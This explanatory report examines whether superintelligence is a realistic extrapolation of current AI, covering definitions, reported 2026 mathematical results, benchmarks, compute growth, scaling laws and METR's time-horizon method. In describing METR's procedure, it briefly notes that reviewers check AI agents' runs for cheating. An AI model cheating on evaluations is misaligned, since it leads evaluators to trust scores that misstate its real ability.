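# Is superintelligence a realistic extrapolation of current AI?

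## What is superintelligence, and what would it mean to extrapolate to it?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms humans across virtually all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to planning and persuasion. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention humans ever needed to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed it under its present name in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Some forecasters now expect superintelligence within a few years, mainly because AI has been improving along fairly regular trends that seem to lead there. Other researchers expect those trends to level off, or expect the effects on the world to come slowly. Still others think the coming systems will look more like a large workforce than one enormous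 mind.

Part of this disagreement is about words. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) says that writers use the main terms interchangeably and that well-known projections rest on sometimes vague definitions. Company heads also use the terms loosely. In July 2026 Elon Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in response to a post about recent AI advances, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he had started thinking about what comes after superintelligence (Fortune, 2026).

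### Artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the lower of the two main milestones, is AI roughly as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold at the median human. It adds that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, since today's models already are.

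OpenAI uses a different standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". When it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

Whether Brockman was right depends on which definition of AGI one uses. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. He thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. A pocket calculator, by contrast, is superhuman at arithmetic but can do little else. Much of the disagreement over AGI comes from confusing how many things a system can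 do with how well it does them.

### Bostrom's definition and his three forms

Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do "in virtually all domains of interest", a definition that *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) repeats. A chess program doesn't qualify, because it greatly exceeds human performance only at chess. Bostrom leaves open how a superintelligence works and whether it is conscious, and *AI as IA* (2025) quotes him at length on this point. It could be one program, a copied human brain or a network of lesser minds.

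He distinguishes three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains with everyday comparisons:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Digital components already switch about ten million times as fast as neurons fire, so there is room for this.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on problems that split into parts, and it gets better when someone adds members or organises them better.
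- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot manage in practice, however long they take. The comparison is with the gap between people and other animals.

These forms are good at different jobs. A person working ten times faster will find a single fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel will find it only slightly sooner than one person would. Bostrom argues that each form could eventually build the others, so in the long run they can all reach the same results. That is plausible, but it helps less in forecasting the next few years, because a system that is merely fast and numerous may need a while to invent something cleverer than itself.

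Humanity as a whole already outperforms any single person, but Bostrom doesn't count it as a collective superintelligence because he compares collectives with systems that exist today. As EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* puts it, the system must vastly outstrip any *current* cognitive system across many very general domains. Those current systems include companies, governments and scientific fields.

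### A stricter test

"Exceeds humans" can mean exceeding the typical person, the best person or everyone together. Genewein and colleagues set their definition near the top of that range. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must finish at least ten times faster. Such a group is comparable to an entire research field or a large corporation, and the superintelligence must outperform it in virtually all areas of human activity.

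The experts in this thought experiment may use only the technology of 2010. Without this limit, the standard for comparison would keep rising, because human ability grows with human tools. People with enough time and modern equipment could also, in principle, pass any test by building a superintelligence and giving it the problem.

Genewein and colleagues also considered a higher bar, under which a system counts as superintelligent only if adding a large group of humans would not improve its performance. They dropped it, partly because people would still have to steer such a system towards results they value. They allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of running copies, so the strict test does not require a single giant mind.

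All of these definitions put minds on a scale from less to more intelligent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to assume such a scale without discussing intelligence at any length. Genewein and colleagues do specify one, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. This average puts all agents on a single scale, but two agents with equal scores can have quite different strengths. Genewein and colleagues accept that real systems may be jagged, meaning far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Superb performance in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of ability in management or medicine than a single scale would suggest.

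### The rungs in between

Much current forecasting concerns milestones between AGI and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has named several of them and given them tests. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), for example, is an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. A SAR might still be poor at work unrelated to AI research.

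Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes this testable by specifying that such a system, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States.

Under the same model, superintelligence proper must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. These gaps are measured in standard deviations, which describe how widely people spread around the average. Suppose the best person in a field is four standard deviations above the median, a level reached by roughly one person in 30,000. Superintelligence would then begin at twelve. No real population includes anyone at that level, so the definition itself already extrapolates a human scale far beyond the available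 data.

| Milestone | Whom it must match or beat | At what |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median person | Most cognitive tasks |
| SAR (Lifland and colleagues) | A team of the best human researchers | AI research |
| TED-AI (Lifland and colleagues) | Top human experts | Virtually all tasks |
| Superintelligence (AI Futures Project) | The best human, by twice the gap between best and median | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
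| Superintelligence (Genewein and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for ten years | Virtually all tasks |

People who talk about "superintelligence by 2027" may mean different rungs. The headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, said that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Nine days earlier, Lifland and colleagues had published a forecast in which they thought SAR likely in 2027 and gave TED-AI roughly even odds. A critic who takes "superintelligence" to mean the bottom row of the table will find the date absurd, and may be right about that row even if the forecasters are right about SAR.

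Agreeing on terms would not settle the dispute. Forecasters care about SAR because they think it could lead quickly to everything above it, but they are very uncertain how quickly. In the AI Futures Project's simulations of December 2025, going from SAR to superintelligence sometimes took months and sometimes stalled until more computing power became available. The definition also matters. Genewein and colleagues consider broad expert-level AI arguably a form of superintelligence already, though it falls short of their strict test. Because they let millions of copies count as one system, the distance from TED-AI to the top of the table depends heavily on how well the copies work together.

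### What an extrapolation needs

Extrapolating means extending a measured trend past the last measurement. An argument that does this is only as strong as the weakest of its three parts: the trend, a reason to expect it to continue, and a link between what was measured and what people want to know.

One measure that can be extrapolated is a model's time horizon, the length of task it succeeds at half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures this by giving models software tasks and comparing the results with how long skilled people need for the same work. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that the time horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024.

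Forecasts from the same data differ depending on how much of the trend the forecaster fits. Fitting the whole curve gives a doubling time of seven months for the length of tasks a model can do, while fitting only the recent stretch gives three and a half months. Going from one-day tasks to tasks that fill a working year of 250 days takes about eight doublings. That would take nearly five years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one.

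The reason to expect the trend to continue is that AI improves largely through growth in effective compute, which means computing power multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better for the money, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by a factor of about eleven. If spending stayed level, the factor would fall to 4.5, and no one could have predicted the slowdown from the past trend alone. AI that speeds up AI research could instead make progress faster. The AI Futures Project borrows a rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far, and its forecasters say they would never confidently project this one for thirty years. By the same rule, the faster doubling since 2024 will probably last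 only two or three more years.

A forecast can be right about a measured trend and wrong about what it will lead to. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs, projected when supercomputers would match it, and predicted human-level AI by 2010. Hardware improved much as he expected, but human-level AI did not appear because nobody yet knew how to write the program. In 1999 Moravec moved his date to 2040. (The AI Futures Project thinks his method still did well compared with what his contemporaries would have said.) Forecasts based on the time horizon have a similar weakness. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that nobody knows which horizon would let a company do without its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.

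The link is even weaker for superintelligence. An oversimplified calculation treats DeepMind's test as one very long task, say 20,000 experts working for ten years. That is 200,000 working years, or about 26 doublings from a one-day task, which would take fifteen years at the slower pace and seven or eight at the faster one. But a job for 20,000 people is different in kind from a very long job for one person, and METR's tasks come from software. The measure also fails for tasks no human can do, because there is no human working time to measure them by.

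### Three claims that people tend to bundle

Williams, a philosopher, splits the case for near-term superintelligence into three claims. The first, imminent recursive self-improvement, is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that this loop will dramatically speed up progress. The second, imminent superintelligence, is that the loop will soon produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third, imminent transformation, is that these systems will remake the world soon after they arrive, perhaps achieving a century of technological progress in a decade, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live.

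Someone can consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two. An AI company might automate its research and make rapid progress for a while, until each further improvement needs more experiments than its computers can run. Or automated research might produce systems that excel at programming and mathematics but remain mediocre at work where success is hard to check. Someone could also accept the first two claims and still think that factories, hospitals and courts would change more slowly than AI does.

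The third claim can be true even if the second is false. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. Existing abilities would then spread very widely, even if the best models stopped improving.

Williams points out that each claim combines a direction, a speed and a scale. He is sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks their strongest arguments apply only to speed and scale, and that none is conclusive. This is a real concession to the forecasters, but its practical value is limited, because a government that knows AI will someday automate research still does not know whether it has two years or thirty to prepare.

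### Three positions

People who expect superintelligence soon, such as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in *AI 2027* (2025), think AI will take over AI research within a few years and surpass the best humans at nearly everything soon afterwards. They predict that its effects over the next decade will exceed those of the Industrial Revolution.

People who expect slower or bounded progress think that the trends will flatten, or that even very capable AI will take decades to spread through the economy. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold the second view and call AI a "normal technology".

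A third group expects general capability to come from many coordinated agents. An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. No single agent has to be general, so this group thinks how agents divide, exchange and check their work matters at least as much as how capable the best model is.

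## What can AI do now, and where does it still fail?

In late 2026, what AI can do depends heavily on the field. AI models have recently settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, but they still misread scientific images and write papers that experts can barely follow.

### Four results from autumn 2026

The best-known result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on 20 November 2026 by Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, who found it with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns prime numbers, which become rarer as numbers grow, but irregularly. A formula estimates how many primes lie below any given number, and the hypothesis tightly limits how far the true count can stray from such an estimate. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and mathematicians spent more than 160 years trying to prove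 it.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of code instead of a conventional paper. The code is written for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that several independently written checkers accepted the proof, and that two tools confirmed it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis.

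Alpöge steered the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with an easier version of the setting, then moved the search to another setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with the decisive idea, a way to imitate an older proof method in a setting where its central concept had no obvious meaning. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument himself. A prose version exceeded 250,000 pages, and nobody can yet explain the proof from end to end.

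The second result is about multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The school method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n grids. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 researchers had reached 2.371. Many expected the minimum to be 2, because the answer alone has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof by OpenAI's AI that the minimum is exactly 9/4. For large grids, doubling the size therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with 8 with the school method.

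In October, OpenAI released a proof that 9/4 is achievable, which several human researchers have since re-proved in their own ways. In November, it released a proof that no algorithm can do better. This second part is much harder because it must cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. In a blog post titled *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he had never expected proving any minimum above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the central problem of his field. The result will not make computers faster, though, since it describes how the number of steps grows for enormous matrices.

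The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and after decades of tiny improvements many theorists assumed that the exponent could not go below 2. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, refuted that assumption with an algorithm, discovered by Claude, that lowers the exponent to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers this saves less than 2% of the steps, ignoring overheads. The theoretical effect is larger, because earlier researchers had shown how to convert many other problems into the one that Claude's algorithm solves, so those problems now have faster algorithms too. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches and failed. After Claude succeeded, they simplified and strengthened its algorithm and derived further consequences.

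The last result is a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point of a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Earlier algorithms either fell just short of this or relied on random choices. The three researchers say in a statement included in Aaronson (2026), *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, that OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention" and that they then verified, simplified and clarified its work.

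The same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of another conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which theorists had long seen as an easier problem to solve before P versus NP. More than one company therefore has this ability.

AI produced the central ideas in all four results, but besides doing a final check, people had built the theories and conversions that the proofs use, and in the Riemann case a specialist chose the route. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, made a similar point about earlier OpenAI proofs. MINT's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that he rejected talk of replacing mathematicians, because the system drew on more than a century of accumulated theory. Human mathematicians draw on the same theory, so his point weakens the claim that AI works alone more than the claim that it is good at mathematics.

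It is also unclear whether the Riemann result was beyond human reach. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival 900-page draft proof without AI. Mathematicians are still working through it. If it holds up, a person could prove the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and the striking thing about Alpöge and Claude's work would be its timeline of less than six weeks.

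### What agents do in software

Programming agents now take on work that teams used to do. Genewein and colleagues report that an AI-run translation of Bun, a 500,000-line software project, into another programming language took less than two weeks. They also report that AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs for them. Each flaw would have let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it.

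Ordinary programming has changed less, but measurably. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates how long one contributor's work in a day would have taken a skilled engineer without AI. The estimate exceeded 24 hours for 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

AI-written code can pass automatic tests and still be clumsy or hard to maintain. According to METR's *Notes* in March 2026, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Newer agents may do better, but a high test score does not by itself show that their work is useful. Some benchmarks have since adapted. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, now uses one that grades each change on whether a maintainer would accept it.

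### Where the same models fail

Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It scores accuracy separately from hallucination, which means making up an answer instead of declining to give one. Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. The first guesses at the other 40 and gets them wrong, while the second declines to answer them. Their accuracy is the same, but only the second model's answers can be trusted. Accuracy on this test makes up 10% of Artificial Analysis's overall score for each model, and avoiding hallucination makes up 5%, so guessing can lower that score by at most five points out of 100.

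AI models also often get questions about scientific images wrong. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models three times on each of 161 such questions, with tools for inspecting the images and running code. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%, answering 103 of the questions correctly all three times. Using the tools more did not reliably raise scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used them 3.6 times as often per task as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored almost the same, 60% against 59%. A laboratory could not leave such work to a model unsupervised, though people would not necessarily do better on these images.

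Ill-defined tasks, such as explaining a proof, are harder to score because nobody can write down in advance what a good answer looks like. The hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard problems. Experts had been unable to prove the conjecture, and Lean had certified the AI's proof, but the explanation fell short of what experts expect of a graduate student. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for many years, found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", her husband Aaronson reports in *Shtetl-Optimized*.

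Overall scores hide this sort of contrast. Artificial Analysis combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. The best model scored 58 when the firm launched the current version on 27 October 2026. The firm replaces tests and questions that have become too easy, so the scale changes as models improve, and a score of 58 doesn't mean AI is 58% of the way to a fixed goal. The index also compares models with one another, so it is a poor guide to where people still do better.

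Physical work is mostly outside these measurements and outside the usual definitions of superintelligence, which cover cognitive tasks. A system could therefore qualify as superintelligent and still need people to build its machines and run its experiments. Genewein and colleagues do not forecast progress in general robotics.

### Jaggedness and checkable answers

AI's abilities are jagged, and what is difficult for people is a poor guide to what is difficult for AI. AI is strongest in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can quickly check a formal proof or run a program without waiting for a human opinion. Companies can use such checks in training: a model attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass. These fields also have a large written record to learn from. Wedding planning is harder to train for, because a planner gets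 only one attempt per wedding and the couple may disagree about how it went.

Checking also helps after training. If an AI finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts, a company with a reliable checker can discard the 999 failures and publish the success. Without a checker, someone has to find the correct proof among a thousand plausible ones, which makes such a low success rate nearly useless. OpenAI's October release is a small example. Maier notes that the company withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had been checked in Lean, after someone found a sign error.

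Having answers that a computer can check does not seem to be enough for AI to speed up discovery in a field. METR, which measures time horizons, searched public records for signs of acceleration in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026). It found a sharp acceleration in computer security, a likely one in mathematics that is hard to measure, and no clear change in the optimisation of algorithms.

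The security figures count reported vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that an attacker might use:

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | 2026 reports attributed to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 15 |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 26 |

People explicitly credit AI with much of the rise in the first two rows and little of it in the others, though they may use AI without saying so. Many of the flaws are also minor. In cURL, 12 of the 15 attributed to AI had the lowest severity rating. Across all software, one database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Attackers can take months or years to exploit a flaw after its discovery, so that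 gap may narrow.

METR had weaker evidence for mathematics. Monthly submissions in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. By August, AI had helped solve only three problems from several well-known lists of open problems. That count is already out of date, because two more problems on those lists have since been solved. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported, and the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

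Optimisation doesn't fit neatly with the theory that AI does best where its work is easy to check. Anyone can measure whether a chess program wins more games or whether a small language model trains faster. Yet the chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual pace, and METR found only one change credited to a language model, which made the program 0.6% faster. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, AI made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. So objective feedback that is easy to get is not enough by itself. METR suggests other possible explanations: people may have spent far more on AI for finding security flaws, some problems may suit AI better, and companies may keep their best algorithms secret.

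METR had also listed the matrix multiplication exponent among the series with no acceleration. Six human improvements since 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024. Less than two months after METR's note, OpenAI's October result lowered it by about fifty times as much. The flat trend in August was evidently weak evidence of what would happen by October, and the other optimisation records could jump too. They could also stay flat, since a famous theoretical problem may attract far more computing power than a chess engine.

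Discoveries are also an uneven measure of AI's progress across fields. As METR points out, most science has no single number by which to judge it, and where such a number exists, results are usually easy to check. Progress is therefore easiest to see in the fields where AI has an advantage. In fields such as history or management, both weak and strong progress might escape notice.

### From some domains to all

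The mathematical results rule out the sceptical claim that AI models have made no discoveries. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel could still observe that models had memorised nearly every known fact and yet, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. Even specialists misjudged the pace. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Anyone who bases a long-range forecast on something AI can't do today should have a reason to think the weakness will last.

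It is much less certain what these results imply about other fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Kai Williams, who quotes him, thinks this could be right, but could also be totally wrong because the ability may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. That possible limit deserves a lot of weight. An AI has to find a proof only once, and a checker can discard every failed attempt. Running a hospital requires acceptable decisions nearly every time, often before anyone can tell whether the last ones were right. Superintelligence, as usually defined, would have to be capable of both kinds of work.

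Much of AI research consists of programming and experiments with measurable results, which suit today's models, but it is harder to check whether a researcher has chosen the right experiments to run. If AI becomes superhuman at choosing experiments too, it could help its developers remove its weaknesses in other fields, and its present unevenness would then be a poor guide to how long those weaknesses will last.

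## How far can the trends in computing power and capability be projected?

Projections of AI progress draw on measurements of what companies put into building models and what the finished models can do. The inputs are easier to project because chips, power plants and data centres take years to plan. But they are less direct evidence about whether superintelligence is realistic, since more computing power matters only if it makes models more capable.

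### Ten billion times more effective compute

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold to be conservative. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. The industry could then run ten billion copies of an AI model for every copy it runs today, more than the number of people on Earth.

Small changes to the yearly growth rate make a large difference over a decade. Without rounding that rate, total growth would be about 32 billion-fold. Genewein and colleagues also cite a newer estimate that algorithms are becoming six times as efficient each year, rather than three, which would raise the total to about 33 trillion-fold. If spending stopped growing now but hardware and algorithms kept improving as before, the total would be 3.4 million-fold. The highest of these figures is about ten million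 times the lowest.

Hardware has improved at about the stated rate for six decades, but the figures for spending and algorithms rest on roughly one decade of data. Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less computing an old result needs today. The computing needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, has fallen by about a factor of three each year. This measure covers only what AI could already do, and the same improvements may make a larger or smaller difference on a task that no model has yet managed.

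### What could slow the inputs

Spending will probably hit a limit first, because growth of 2.5-fold a year compounds to nearly a hundredfold in five years. An industry that spends $100 billion this year would have to spend almost $10 trillion in the fifth year from now, close to a tenth of current annual world output. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, argues that the build-up can't last much more than a few years, since continuing it after 2030 would cost trillions.

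So far, revenue has grown even faster than spending. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's quarterly growth had slowed to about 47% in the third quarter of 2026, but even that pace would more than quadruple revenue in a year. Anthropic has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter level, so the plan works only if revenue keeps growing fast.

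Electricity is a tighter constraint than these revenue figures suggest. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 (Enlit World, *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) projected in November 2026 that they would use 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, and that AI facilities would account for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

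A rough calculation shows how far the IEA's projection falls short of DeepMind's trend. Suppose AI used a tenth of data centres' electricity in 2025, and computing per unit of electricity improves as fast as computing per dollar, 1.5-fold a year. Hundredfold growth in spending would require nearly 5,000 terawatt-hours for AI alone by 2030, whereas the IEA's projection leaves about 435 for AI. On those assumptions, effective compute would grow about sevenfold a year rather than elevenfold, which is still extremely fast. Electricity use could also exceed the IEA's projection, and governments could change their policies.

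Chips are scarce too. The IEA lists shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment among the limits on growth, along with delays in connecting data centres to the grid. The cost of renting computing power had historically fallen about 30% a year, but Todd reports that it rose 30% in four months early in 2026. A price rise can mean that supply is short, that AI has become more useful, or both. If AI has become more useful, the boom is more likely to continue, because demand for AI would help pay for more factories.

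The supply of good human writing for training is finite, and companies can't order more of it as they can with chips. Genewein and colleagues think companies may get around this fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate through practice in simulations and in the real world. This is easiest in fields where answers can be checked, so it may help less in a subject such as management.

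None of these limits looks likely to stop growth before 2030. Genewein and colleagues think the current pace could continue until at least then, which they estimate would mean about a thousandfold increase. Extending the trend for a decade is much more doubtful. Growth in spending accounts for a factor of about 9,500 in the ten-billionfold increase, and spending cannot grow at that rate for ten years without outgrowing the economy that pays for it.

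### Why a scaling law does not predict ability

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to past training runs to predict the result of a larger one. It usually predicts a model's loss, a measure of error that is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that loss falls as a power of the computing used in training, with an exponent of about 0.05. Multiplying compute by ten then multiplies loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, so each tenfold increase lowers loss by about 11%. Ten such increases would lower it by about two thirds. (Later formulas add a floor, because nobody can predict human writing perfectly, so the real drop would be smaller.)

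Loss matters as a guide to what a model can do, but it can be a poor one. It averages prediction error across a text, and most words are easy to guess, so the one digit that makes a calculation right or wrong barely affects it. A model can therefore get much better at arithmetic while its loss hardly changes.

Small improvements can also matter a lot when a task has many steps. If an agent must get 100 steps right and succeeds at each 99% of the time, it finishes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes 90% of the time. Smooth progress in accuracy can thus look like a sudden jump in ability, or produce no visible change for years if the agent starts out almost never finishing.

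Genewein and colleagues say scaling laws have predicted improvement well over limited ranges, but they also cite cases where simple scaling laws fail. They leave open whether ability grows in proportion to effective compute or whether each equal gain in ability takes several times more compute than the last. In the first case, ten billion times more compute would transform what AI can do. In the second, it might bring only steady progress. Finding out which case is closer to the truth requires measuring ability itself.

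### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced, uses human working time as a measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do software, machine-learning and security tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, and for the rest it relies on estimates.
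2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the task length at which that chance is 50%.

On this curve, an agent with horizon *h* has a 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*) chance of succeeding at a task that takes people time *t*, where *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is one half when *t* equals *h*.

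A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success varies from one task to another. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often be faster.

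In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the time horizon of AI models had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record and every 131 days from 2023 onwards. Its update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

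In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis while treating the human task times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that size is only 1.2 doublings, which would shift a forecast by about four months at the recent pace. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that has not been tested.

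### How the capabilities index combines benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly everything on them and later models pass nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes an index that combines nearly 40 of them into one scale.

The method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. Suppose one group of pupils sits an easy exam and a medium one, while another group sits the medium exam and a hard one. The shared exam shows how the two groups compare, and therefore how much harder the hard exam is than the easy one. The index does the same with models and benchmarks, so a model doesn't have to take every test. It assigns each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, using the values that best explain all the scores together. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises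 along an S-shaped curve as *C* − *D* grows.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and everything else follows from those two choices.

On this scale, the best models improved by 6 points a year before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since the first of these appeared in September 2024, Epoch AI finds, the best models have improved by 14 points a year, or 70% of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. (On Anthropic's internal version of the index, progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, METR estimates in EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).)

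Claude Fable 5 set the latest record in Epoch AI's September data, scoring 162.5 in June 2026, almost exactly on the trend line. No model beat it in the following nine weeks, but the data end in mid-August, before GPT-6 Astra came out. The trend line, which is based on only 13 record-setting models, reaches 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176.

METR and Epoch AI use similar mathematics but estimate task difficulty differently. METR bases it on how long people take to do the tasks, so its results can be interpreted in human terms, but it needs people who can do them. Epoch AI's index infers difficulty from the models' own scores. It can therefore keep rising past anything people can do, but no score on it corresponds to the level of a top expert, let alone superintelligence.

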